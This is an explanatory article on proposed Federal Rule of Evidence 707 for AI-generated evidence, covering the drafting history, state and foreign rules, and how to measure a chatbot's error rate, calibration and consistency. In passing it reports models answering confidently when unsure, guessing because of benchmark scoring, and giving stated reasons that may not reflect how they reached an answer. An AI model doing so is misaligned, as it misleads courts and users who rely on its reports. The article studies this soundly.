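The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules first considered adding a section to Rule 702. But it had amended that rule only in 2023, and it thought a passage about machines would be out of place in a rule for every kind of expert, so it wrote a new rule. The Standing Committee, the judiciary's main rules committee, approved the draft for publication on June 10, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The advisory committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). It rewrote the draft in May 2026.

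| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave it | "A product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert, on the same condition |
| Requirements | Those of Rule 702(a)–(d), by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Means of proof | Not specified | "Ordinarily" an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof in "exceptional circumstances" |
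| Notice to the other side | None | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond |
| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge can accept by judicial notice |
| Definition | None | A "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set |

The rule for evidence offered without an expert ordinarily still requires one, but that expert may persuade the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. The jurors would then see the printout but would not see anyone cross-examined about it.

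Before the committee's autumn meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents business defendants and their lawyers, proposed in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* discussing whether such evidence "can be meaningfully tested at trial" without a sponsoring expert. The draft note suggests that the opponent could bring its own data and expert, or show that the system had produced inconsistent answers, and that the judge could warn the jury that machines make mistakes. But the construction company would still have to pay an expert to challenge a figure that nobody defends in person. If the judge needed an expert's explanation to find the system reliable, the jury probably needs it too.

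The redraft describes an expert who can explain the model and show that it estimates lost sales reliably. That expert might well cost the shop more than an economist who could estimate the loss directly, so the shop would have little reason to offer the printout.

### Could a chatbot pass the drafters' checks?

The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider. These checks are easiest to apply to a specialized system, such as face-comparison software, and each is somewhat hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

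The judge would first consider whether the training data represent the population in the case. Facial recognition software trained on too few faces of one ethnic group may misidentify members of that group. Chatbot developers disclose little about their training text, and even a full list of sources would tell a judge little about how accurate the model is about small-town hardware shops. The judge could learn more from the documents the owner attached and from a test that reports errors for each kind of shop. So a chatbot would probably fail this check as drafted, but a party could use such evidence to achieve the same purpose.

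The system should also have passed tests in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case. Developers publish their models' scores in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but those scores don't show how well a model estimates what a shop would have sold if its street had stayed open. The drafters also warn about "function creep", the use of a process for purposes nobody intended. That warning is hard to apply to a product that its developer sells for almost any purpose. The owner could satisfy this check with a test like the one the economist would need, on similar shops whose streets stayed open, but hasn't run one.

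The judge next checks what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A business that uses a fixed version of a model through its own software and keeps full logs could satisfy the judge. The owner, who used an ordinary chatbot account, may have only the conversation. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, an audit should report the results of many runs, and the judge should not insist that a second run produce exactly $420,000.

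A chatbot does best on independent evaluation and access. Outside researchers constantly test the leading models, and the construction company can question a popular chatbot for the price of a subscription, whereas defendants who want to examine proprietary forensic software have often had to fight for access in court. But outside researchers seldom test how well models estimate a shop's losses, and the construction company needs to question the version that answered the owner, which the provider may have retired.

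Finally, the opponent should receive enough information about how and why the process works, similar to what a human expert would disclose. The shop could hand over the prompts, attached files and retrieved documents, but it couldn't be confident about the model's reasons, because the reasons a model gives when asked may not describe the process that produced the figure.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the drafters think the judge should usually exclude the output. But they allow the proponent to overcome this through an expert who describes the system's training and the validation studies that show a low error rate. For a chatbot, admission would depend almost entirely on the error rate. The judge would exclude the owner's printout. A company that had tested a fixed version of the chatbot on several hundred comparable shops, kept the logs and let its opponent run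 the same tests would have a reasonable chance of getting the output admitted.

### Do existing rules already close the gap?

The Justice Department told the committee that the rule "would serve little purpose" because judges can already control AI evidence with existing rules. It supported this with a full-page diagram, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, arguing that the expert rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

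A judge could reason this way today and hold that an owner who isn't qualified to estimate lost sales can't avoid Rule 701 by reading an estimate from a screen. The argument is sensible, but the rules don't require a judge to accept it, because the owner can give the same reply as the police officer who quotes ChatGPT. Even Jeffrey Bellin, who prefers a hearsay rule to Rule 707, agrees there is a gap.

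*Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, argues that the proposal "rests on a flawed premise" because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description of AI output is right, but it supports the committee's proposal, since Rule 702 would already cover the output if it were testimony. The committee borrows Rule 702's requirements because the jury would use the $420,000 figure just as it would use an economist's estimate.

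A few commenters objected that AI evidence without an expert was not yet a problem, and that the committee should wait to see how the technology develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. According to Law360, other litigators warned that judges are accepting it at face value. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

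A shortage of published rulings doesn't settle whether to act early, because if a judge admits a facial recognition match without questioning it and the defense doesn't object, there may be no ruling to find. The case for acting early is strongest in criminal trials, where the defendant may go to prison and often can't pay for an expert to test the software. In a dispute between two businesses, the opponent usually has the money and the motive to object.

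### Which machines should the rule cover?

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The term covers an electronic scale's readings, a spreadsheet and a phone's location record. The 2025 text exempted "simple scientific instruments", but many readers found that phrase vague and unnecessary. Andrea Roth's suggestions for describing the evidence more precisely were especially influential, according to Law360. The committee dropped the exemption and limited the rule to artificial intelligence.

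The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and is still wide. Read literally, it covers a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to the shop's past sales and extends it by six months, because the spreadsheet makes a prediction in pursuit of an objective that a person set. The definition may also be too narrow. If an ordinary accounting program has a mistake in its code, its estimate of the shop's loss may be as wrong as the model's, but a judge might decide that the program is not AI and that Rule 707 doesn't apply.

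The rule's other limit is more useful. The rule covers only output that would require an expert if a person gave it, so it excludes an electronic scale's reading whether or not anyone calls the scale AI. The committee could have relied on that limit alone and covered all computer output. Judges would then not have to decide what counts as AI, but parties would argue about routine software that nobody doubts.

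Some critics wanted the rule to set its own requirements rather than rely on those of Rule 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes one statement objecting that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. The objection has some merit, because a judge can separate a human expert's sound method from its careless application, but a language model's method and its application are the same computation. Furman's report gives the reason for keeping the link to Rule 702. With separate requirements, the same AI output would face one test if an expert testified about it and another if nobody did, and parties could choose the easier one. The redraft addresses the vocabulary problem in the note, where the checks refer to training data, validation and access.

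### Would the rule encourage evidence without experts?

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets and limited government, supports the rule's goals but argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

*AI in the Courtroom*, from the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the 2025 text of the rule could help defendants in white-collar cases by giving them "a defined pathway" for offering an AI-driven forensic accounting report. They would have to show that the system's method and data were reliable, but the text did not require them to call an expert to do it.

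The 2025 text would have loosened or tightened the law, depending on what the law requires now. The Justice Department holds that the existing rules already demand an expert, in which case the text would have created a way to do without one. The committee holds that the existing rules let in some output with little more than proof that it is genuine, in which case the text would have made that output harder to admit. The May redraft is safer on either view because it normally requires an expert. Its drafters expect the standards to be "impossible to meet" in ordinary cases without one.

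### AI that validates itself

Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time. Others argued that this was too strict, because unbiased tests could show that a system is reliable, and AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert-only rule obsolete. The committee's phrase "exceptional circumstances" is a compromise between these groups.

An AI system could validate itself in several ways, some much more informative than others. The simplest is to report that it is reliable. Suppose a judge thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that 95% of reliable models and 90% of unreliable ones would describe themselves as reliable. If the model describes itself as reliable, the judge should raise the probability that it is from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The report is nearly worthless as evidence because an unreliable model would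 probably give it too.

A system could instead attach something that another program can check, such as a formal mathematical proof. This is excellent evidence, but it relies on the checking program for validation, and no such program exists for an estimate of what a shop would have sold.

The most realistic possibility is a system that runs its own validation study. It might predict the sales of 500 shops, compare the predictions with the real figures and report its errors. This could make testing much cheaper, which would help a small business that can't afford an economist. But the real sales figures would have to come from outside the system, the model must not have had access to them beforehand, and the construction company should be able to repeat the study. Someone would also have to explain why those 500 shops resemble this one.

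If all of that were in place, requiring a live expert in every case would exclude some good evidence. A court could read the study and the opponent's attempt to reproduce it. So the committee was right to leave an exception and to keep it narrow while such studies are rare.

### Where the proposal stands

Rule 707 is not in force, and no version of it is open for public comment. In May 2026 the committee agreed that its changes were large enough to require a second round of comments but decided not to start one yet. It wanted specialists in AI and law to examine the draft at its next meeting and help it decide whether a rule was needed. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) reported "continued consideration of a possible New Rule 707" to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, but did not ask the conference to act.

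The October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The speakers included staff from OpenAI and Meta and the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Her doubt matters for the draft deepfake rule because it suggests that courts will have to rely on a file's history. It matters little for Rule 707, where everyone agrees that a machine produced the evidence.

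Law360 reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. So the proposal is inactive and may well be abandoned, but the committee could return to the draft text.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date for a revived rule more than three years away. Under the normal timetable, if the Standing Committee approved the redraft in June 2027, the judiciary could publish it that August and take comments until early 2028. The rules committee, the Standing Committee and the Judicial Conference would then vote in turn during 2028. The Supreme Court would have until May 1, 2029, to adopt the rule, which would take effect on December 1, 2029, unless Congress intervened. Until then, the shop's judge must use the existing rules but can still apply the draft's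 checks when deciding whether the printout would mislead the jury.

### What American states have done

States can write their own evidence rules without waiting for the federal committee, but according to Bellin's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, they have not reached a consensus.

In 2025, Louisiana's legislature required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. It also made it a violation to offer, without disclosing it, evidence that they know or should know is false or artificially manipulated. Because the law addresses fakes, the shop's lawyer could comply fully by confirming that the printout shows what the model answered, no matter how bad the estimate is.

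California's legislature also focused on fakes. In 2025 it passed a bill that would have told the state's Judicial Council to consider rules for assessing claims that AI had generated or altered evidence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A New York bill, first introduced in 2023, comes closer to Rule 707. It distinguishes evidence that AI created from evidence that AI processed. The proponent of either kind would have to establish that the specific use of AI was reliable and accurate. The proponent of AI-created evidence would also need substantial support from other admissible evidence.

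That extra requirement would help in the police officer's case, since a chatbot's accusation would not be enough on its own. It would be harder to apply in the shop's case, because the ledgers support the $350,000 fall in sales but not the assumption that sales would otherwise have grown by 5%. A judge who treated the ledgers as support for the whole $420,000 would be trusting an untested estimate because other facts were well documented.

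Other states are watching the federal project. An agenda from the Vermont Judiciary (2026) lists proposed Rule 707 among the developments for its evidence rules committee to discuss. If the federal draft is abandoned, those states will lose a text they might have copied.

### Ontario and England

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules for both acknowledged and hidden AI evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, described them to *Law Times* (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). After consulting lawyers in 2025, the committee heavily amended its proposals and sent them to the province's attorney general. Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

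When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, a judge could require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights code prohibits. The shop could not describe a commercial model's training data in any detail, but its evidence might still be admitted because the judge would have discretion over what to require.

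Evidence would be presumed inadmissible if a party hid that AI produced it. Suppose the owner copied the model's answer into a letter and presented the figure as a personal estimate. If the court found out, the letter would probably hurt the shop's case more than a printout openly submitted as the model's answer. Unlike the federal draft, the presumption gives parties a good reason to disclose that they used AI.

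Ontario has also given more thought to prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The second wording invites a harsher answer. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the rules would not give the other side an automatic right to see them. But if a party withholds them, Lauwers said, "we may not admit the evidence". This is fair, and a federal judge could take the same approach without a new rule. The judge should also ask for discarded attempts on the same terms.

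England has a similar gap in its civil rules. A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, but the rules define an expert as a person instructed to prepare evidence for the case, so the requirement doesn't cover a chatbot's statement. The gap matters less there because judges decide almost all civil cases without a jury and have a broad power to exclude otherwise admissible evidence. An English judge could exclude the shop's printout, or read it and give it little weight.

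The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has concentrated instead on the use of AI to prepare court documents, the subject of its final report in October 2026. The consultation paper that preceded the report proposed that experts disclose any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. That would help the construction company question an economist who relied on a model, but it would not help the company question an owner who brings only a printout.

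English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This puts the burden on the party challenging the computer's output, who may be unable to meet it. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted of offenses such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Few of them could have found the faults, because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. Rule 707 would put the burden on the party offering the output, which is usually better able to choose a system with a good record or test it.

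## Measuring the error rate and calibration

A party that must show its model is reliable needs to know how often the model is wrong about the kind of question at issue. Under *Daubert*, judges should consider a method's error rate, but developers don't publish an error rate for estimates of what a shop would have sold if its street had stayed open. The shop would have to measure it with a validation study, which tests the model on similar questions with known answers.

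### Building a study for the shop's question

The testers first have to decide which questions are similar enough. The model is "80% confident" that the loss exceeded $300,000, meaning that the shop would have sold more than $1.35 million with the street open, or about 96% of the previous year's $1.4 million. As in the economist's test, the testers can check that kind of claim on shops whose streets stayed open. Each test question could give the model one such shop's figures for the earlier year and ask whether its sales in the same months of the next year exceeded 96% of the earlier sales, and how confident the model is. The test shops should resemble this one in size and trade, and shouldn't be just around the corner from road works, where they may have picked up diverted customers.

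The model must not have seen the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so the model can't have learned in training what a shop sold the following summer. If the model can search the web, the testers should block anything published after the test period began.

When the test cases are older, testers can at least check how much the model depends on memory. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested ten models on CaseHOLD, a set of questions built from US court opinions. For each question, the model reads a passage that cites a case and chooses which of five statements describes what that case held. The strongest models chose correctly about three times in four when they saw only the citation, so they had learned a lot of case law in training. But hiding the names and citations lowered accuracy by no more than 5.7 percentage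 points, which suggests that the models could also work from the passage.

The testers then fix the model version, the settings, the attached documents and the owner's exact wording before they see any results. If they tried twelve wordings and reported only the one with the fewest errors, the reported error rate would be too low. Demir tuned some settings on 30% of the questions and reported results only for the other 70%.

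Scoring is simple for the claim about $300,000, because each answer is right or wrong. For the $420,000 estimate, the testers would record how far each prediction was from actual sales. They would also need a rule for refusals, because leaving them out would make a model that declines the hard questions look more accurate than it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions with four options, treats a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence.

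Testers should report how uncertain their result is. Suppose they test the model on 200 shops. It says that sales passed the 96% mark at every shop, and it is right about 123 of them, or 61.5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 68% (a 95% confidence interval). Smaller samples leave more uncertainty, so even a model that made no errors on 30 questions could have a true error rate of almost 10%. The range should also be wider if the 200 shops come from only ten streets, because shops on the same street share a local economy.

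### Why a benchmark score is not the error rate

The shop might prefer to cite a published benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as business, health and law. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

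Even this one result can be reported as two different error rates. The model answered 12% of all questions wrong. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered more than half (12 of 21) wrong instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis calls this second figure the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, presumably because it declines most questions. A lawyer who quotes a "hallucination rate" without defining it could badly mislead a judge.

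An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. They split each answer into separate factual claims and checked whether a reference answer supported each one. When GPT-5 answered questions about EU data protection law using a keyword search, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of the answers included at least one unsupported claim.

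Error rates also vary with the question and the search method. In the same study, 8.3% of GPT-5's answers about a national civil code contained an unsupported claim when it used the keyword search, compared with 36.2% of its answers about data protection law with a different search method. Some unsupported claims may still be true. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that contradicted the reference, the 36.2% fell to 5.3%. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of the models' references to precedents but only 14.8% of their references to statutes, so an average would misstate both rates.

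A benchmark can also leave out questions that have no correct option. On ordinary CaseHOLD questions, one of the five options is always correct, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the correct option in 1,670 questions and added "none of these" to the list. Gemini still picked a wrong holding in 37.8% of those questions, and the other five chatbots did so in 62% to 86%. The second test is closer to real work because a lawyer looking for a precedent often doesn't know whether a suitable one exists.

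A party cannot assume that a newer version of a model makes fewer errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models from the GPT-3.5 period invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, did so for 1.23%, but the rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was 6.57%. These figures exclude citations to real cases that don't support the point they are cited for, so the full error rates are higher.

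The construction company should be equally careful with old numbers. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues found that models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal cases (cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, 2026). Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, and their failures are poor evidence about a model from late 2026.

### Calibration

An error rate counts all of a model's answers equally, but the shop's model also gave a percentage with its claim, so the court needs to know whether the model is calibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid formalized calibration in 1982, using the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 80% of the days when the forecast is an 80% chance of rain.

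Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. The testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average stated confidence − share right|

In the invented study, the model's 200 answers might divide up like this.

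| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 0.015 |
| 70% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.030 |
| 80% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 0.045 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.030 |
| All | 200 | 123 | 61.5% | 0.120 |

The model gave 80% confidence for 50 of the 200 shops and was right about 31 of those 50, which is 62%. That group adds (50 ÷ 200) × |0.80 − 0.62| = 0.045 to the total. The total across all groups is 0.12, which means the stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. The result depends partly on how the testers draw the groups, since confidence that is too high for some answers can cancel out confidence that is too low for others in the same group.

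The Brier score avoids grouping. For each answer, the testers take the stated probability p, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the 50 answers, of which 31 were right and 19 wrong, average (31 × 0.04 + 19 × 0.64) ÷ 50 = 0.268. If the model had given 62% confidence for each answer, the average would have been 0.236. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

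### What the court should make of "80%"

If the model were right 80% of the time at that level of confidence, a result as poor as 31 out of 50 would occur in only about one study in 400. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the judge should not let the jury hear "80% confident" on its own. The study supports saying that when this version of the model gives 80% on questions like this, it is right about 62% of the time, with the true figure probably between 48% and 74%. Because that range extends below 50%, the study doesn't establish that such claims are right more often than wrong.

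A witness could give the jury a corrected figure for the model's confidence. Engineers make a similar correction when they adjust a model's confidence using its record on a separate set of questions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this calibration comes from outside the model, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The correction holds only for the model version, wording and kind of question that were tested.

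### Stated confidence in current models

Without a study of its own, could the court borrow a correction from published research? The published results vary too much for that.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that are almost impossible to know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks at random and always gives 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

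Models do much worse on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 very difficult expert questions. Scale Labs reports a variant of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. At the test's release, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. The leading model now answers 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models are almost equally accurate, at about 46%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how far their stated confidence can be trusted.

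Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was somewhat too low on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, but its calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* was 46 points. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* could submit only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, which favors questions on which models are confidently wrong. Neither test shows how far to trust a model that states 80% confidence in a claim about a shop's sales.

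Small models can be much worse calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small open models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on hard ten-option questions. Calibration can also vary by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence was worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for the probabilities. If the shop's owner had asked the question in one of those languages, a validation study in English would not have been enough.

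### The effect of post-training

Poor calibration comes partly from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards high-scoring answers. One likely reason is that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

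The lost information may still be inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The shop's owner can't do this with an ordinary chatbot account, but a developer or someone running an open model could.

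Further training can also repair calibration. Demir started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose ECE on the modified CaseHOLD questions was 0.504. Training it for 90 minutes on another model's probabilities lowered its ECE to 0.025. Overconfidence can therefore be corrected, and a court shouldn't assume it without looking at measurements of the model in question.

### Why models answer when they should decline

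The model might have done better to tell the owner that nobody could estimate the loss without figures from comparable shops. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often answer such questions anyway.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining. Some facts, such as a person's birthday or one shop's revenue, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but most tests discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with even a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular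 benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring. Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6, so the model does better to decline.

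In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. The company also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but a test that counted only right answers would rank it higher.

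The incentive is not overwhelming, though. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score is now 67, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. So developers can reduce wrong answers while increasing right ones.

More cautious models also decline more questions that have a right answer. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions that had no right one, but it also declined 26.2% of the questions that did. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But a person had to review more questions that did have a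 right holding among the options, 12.7% of all questions instead of 3.0%. A lawyer would probably accept the extra review, since looking up a case takes minutes and citing a wrong one can lead to sanctions.

### From fifty shops to one

The construction company can object that the 62% describes 50 other shops. Suppose this shop sells hardware, as did 20 of the 50 test shops. If the model was right about only 9 of those 20, its accuracy was 45% for hardware shops and 73% for the other 30. The 45% looks more relevant, but with only 20 shops the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. The company could keep narrowing the group, first to hardware shops in small towns, then to those with an elderly owner, until no test cases were left.

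No formula picks the right class. But every expert whose record consists of other cases has the same problem, and courts don't refuse to hear a doctor because her success rate comes from other patients. The parties can limit the argument by agreeing before the test on which features might matter, such as trade, size and location. The testers should then report the results for each group separately, with its range. If the company later raises a new feature, it should have to explain why that feature would affect the model's accuracy.

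Facts about the case can still outweigh the rate for its class. If a large competitor opened next door during the closure and the owner didn't mention it to the model, the shop's sales would probably have fallen even with the street open, whatever happened to the 50 test shops. The 62% is also for one answer per shop, so it doesn't apply if the owner asked ten times and kept the answer that helped.

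### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions, and always states 25% confidence, is perfectly calibrated over a long test, but nobody learns anything from the guesses.

The shop's model has a version of this problem. Sales passed the 96% mark at 61.5% of the 200 test shops. Someone who knew only that could give 61.5% for every shop and would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.237. The model's Brier score is worse, at 0.249. Replacing its percentages with the corrected ones from the table improves the score to 0.232, so its answers do contain a little information. But almost none of that information is in the "80%" group, because the group's corrected figure of 62% is practically the same as the average for all shops.

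Two models with the same calibration can also differ in accuracy. Demir trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on another model's probabilities and a second copy on the correct answers. The two copies had almost identical expected calibration errors, 0.023 and 0.025, but one was right 74.9% of the time and the other 63.8%.

A party that offers a model's estimate should therefore report how a simple alternative performed on the same test. For the shop, the alternative could be to assume that every shop would sell as much as it did the year before. If the model does no better than that assumption, its estimate doesn't help the jury, even if its percentages are perfectly calibrated.

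## Testing consistency, with the meaning of words as the test case

Unlike a validation study, a consistency test needs no known answers, so the construction company can run one on the owner's question. The company can repeat the question word for word, reword it, put it to other models, and ask related questions whose answers must fit together. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the company can show this without proving what the shop actually lost.

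### Repeating the same question

In the simplest test, an expert asks the owner's exact question many times, each time in a new conversation with the same model version, settings and attached documents, and reports every answer. Twenty runs are a reasonable start, but a model that gives a different answer on 5% of runs would still give 20 matching answers about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Before running the test, the expert has to decide what counts as the same answer. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, two runs give the same dollar figure only about a third of the time, but 85% of runs give a figure above $300,000. The model is inconsistent about the amount but fairly consistent about whether the loss was large, so the expert should test whichever claim the shop wants to prove.

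Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran this test on 500 disputes from federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. Each question summarized the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. They set the temperature to zero and asked each model every question 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument, so a person who read only one could not have known that the model had also given the opposite answer.

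Those models date from 2024, and the disputes had divided experienced judges. Newer models are more consistent on questions with a definite answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions on a law school admission test. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) ran GPT-5 three times on two sets of logic problems, and all three answers matched on 93.6% of one set and 82.0% of the other. These rates are weak evidence of how consistently a model would answer the shop's question, which depends on judgment.

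Consistency over time needs to be tested separately. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with nested exceptions. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% in March and 98.5% in April under the same model name, and several other results changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later. Although the score improved, a court that relied on the March figure would have had the wrong error rate by April.

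### Rewording the question

The expert next writes several versions of the question that mean the same thing, preferably before seeing any answers. For example, "How much did the closure cost us?" can be reworded as "How much did the shop lose because of the closure?" "Why did our sales fall?" is a different question, so a different answer to it would not show that the model is inconsistent.

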